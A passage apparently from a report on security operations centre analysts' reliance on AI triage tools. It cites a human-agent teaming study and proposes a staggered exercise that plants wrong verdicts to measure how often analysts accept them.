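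The closest support comes from other tasks, including the process control experiments in which people learned from an automated aid's failures. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a logistics task, people who received early guidance on how to use an AI partner's help formed much more robust teams than those who learned at their own pace. The study did not involve cyber defence, but it suggests giving SOC staff guided practice with the tool before an exercise, so that planners measure reliance on the tool rather than unfamiliarity with its controls.

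SOCs could test the effect of an exercise by staggering it. Half the analysts, chosen at random, would take part in spring and the rest in autumn. Between the two sessions, supervisors would occasionally plant a wrong verdict in everyone's ordinary queue, with someone ready to step in if it affected a real alert. With eight analysts in each half and one planted error per analyst every two weeks, three months would give about 48 judgements per group. That might be enough to detect a fall from 46% to 17% in the share of planted errors accepted, but not a modest improvement. Supervisors would also have to count the correct verdicts that each group rejected.
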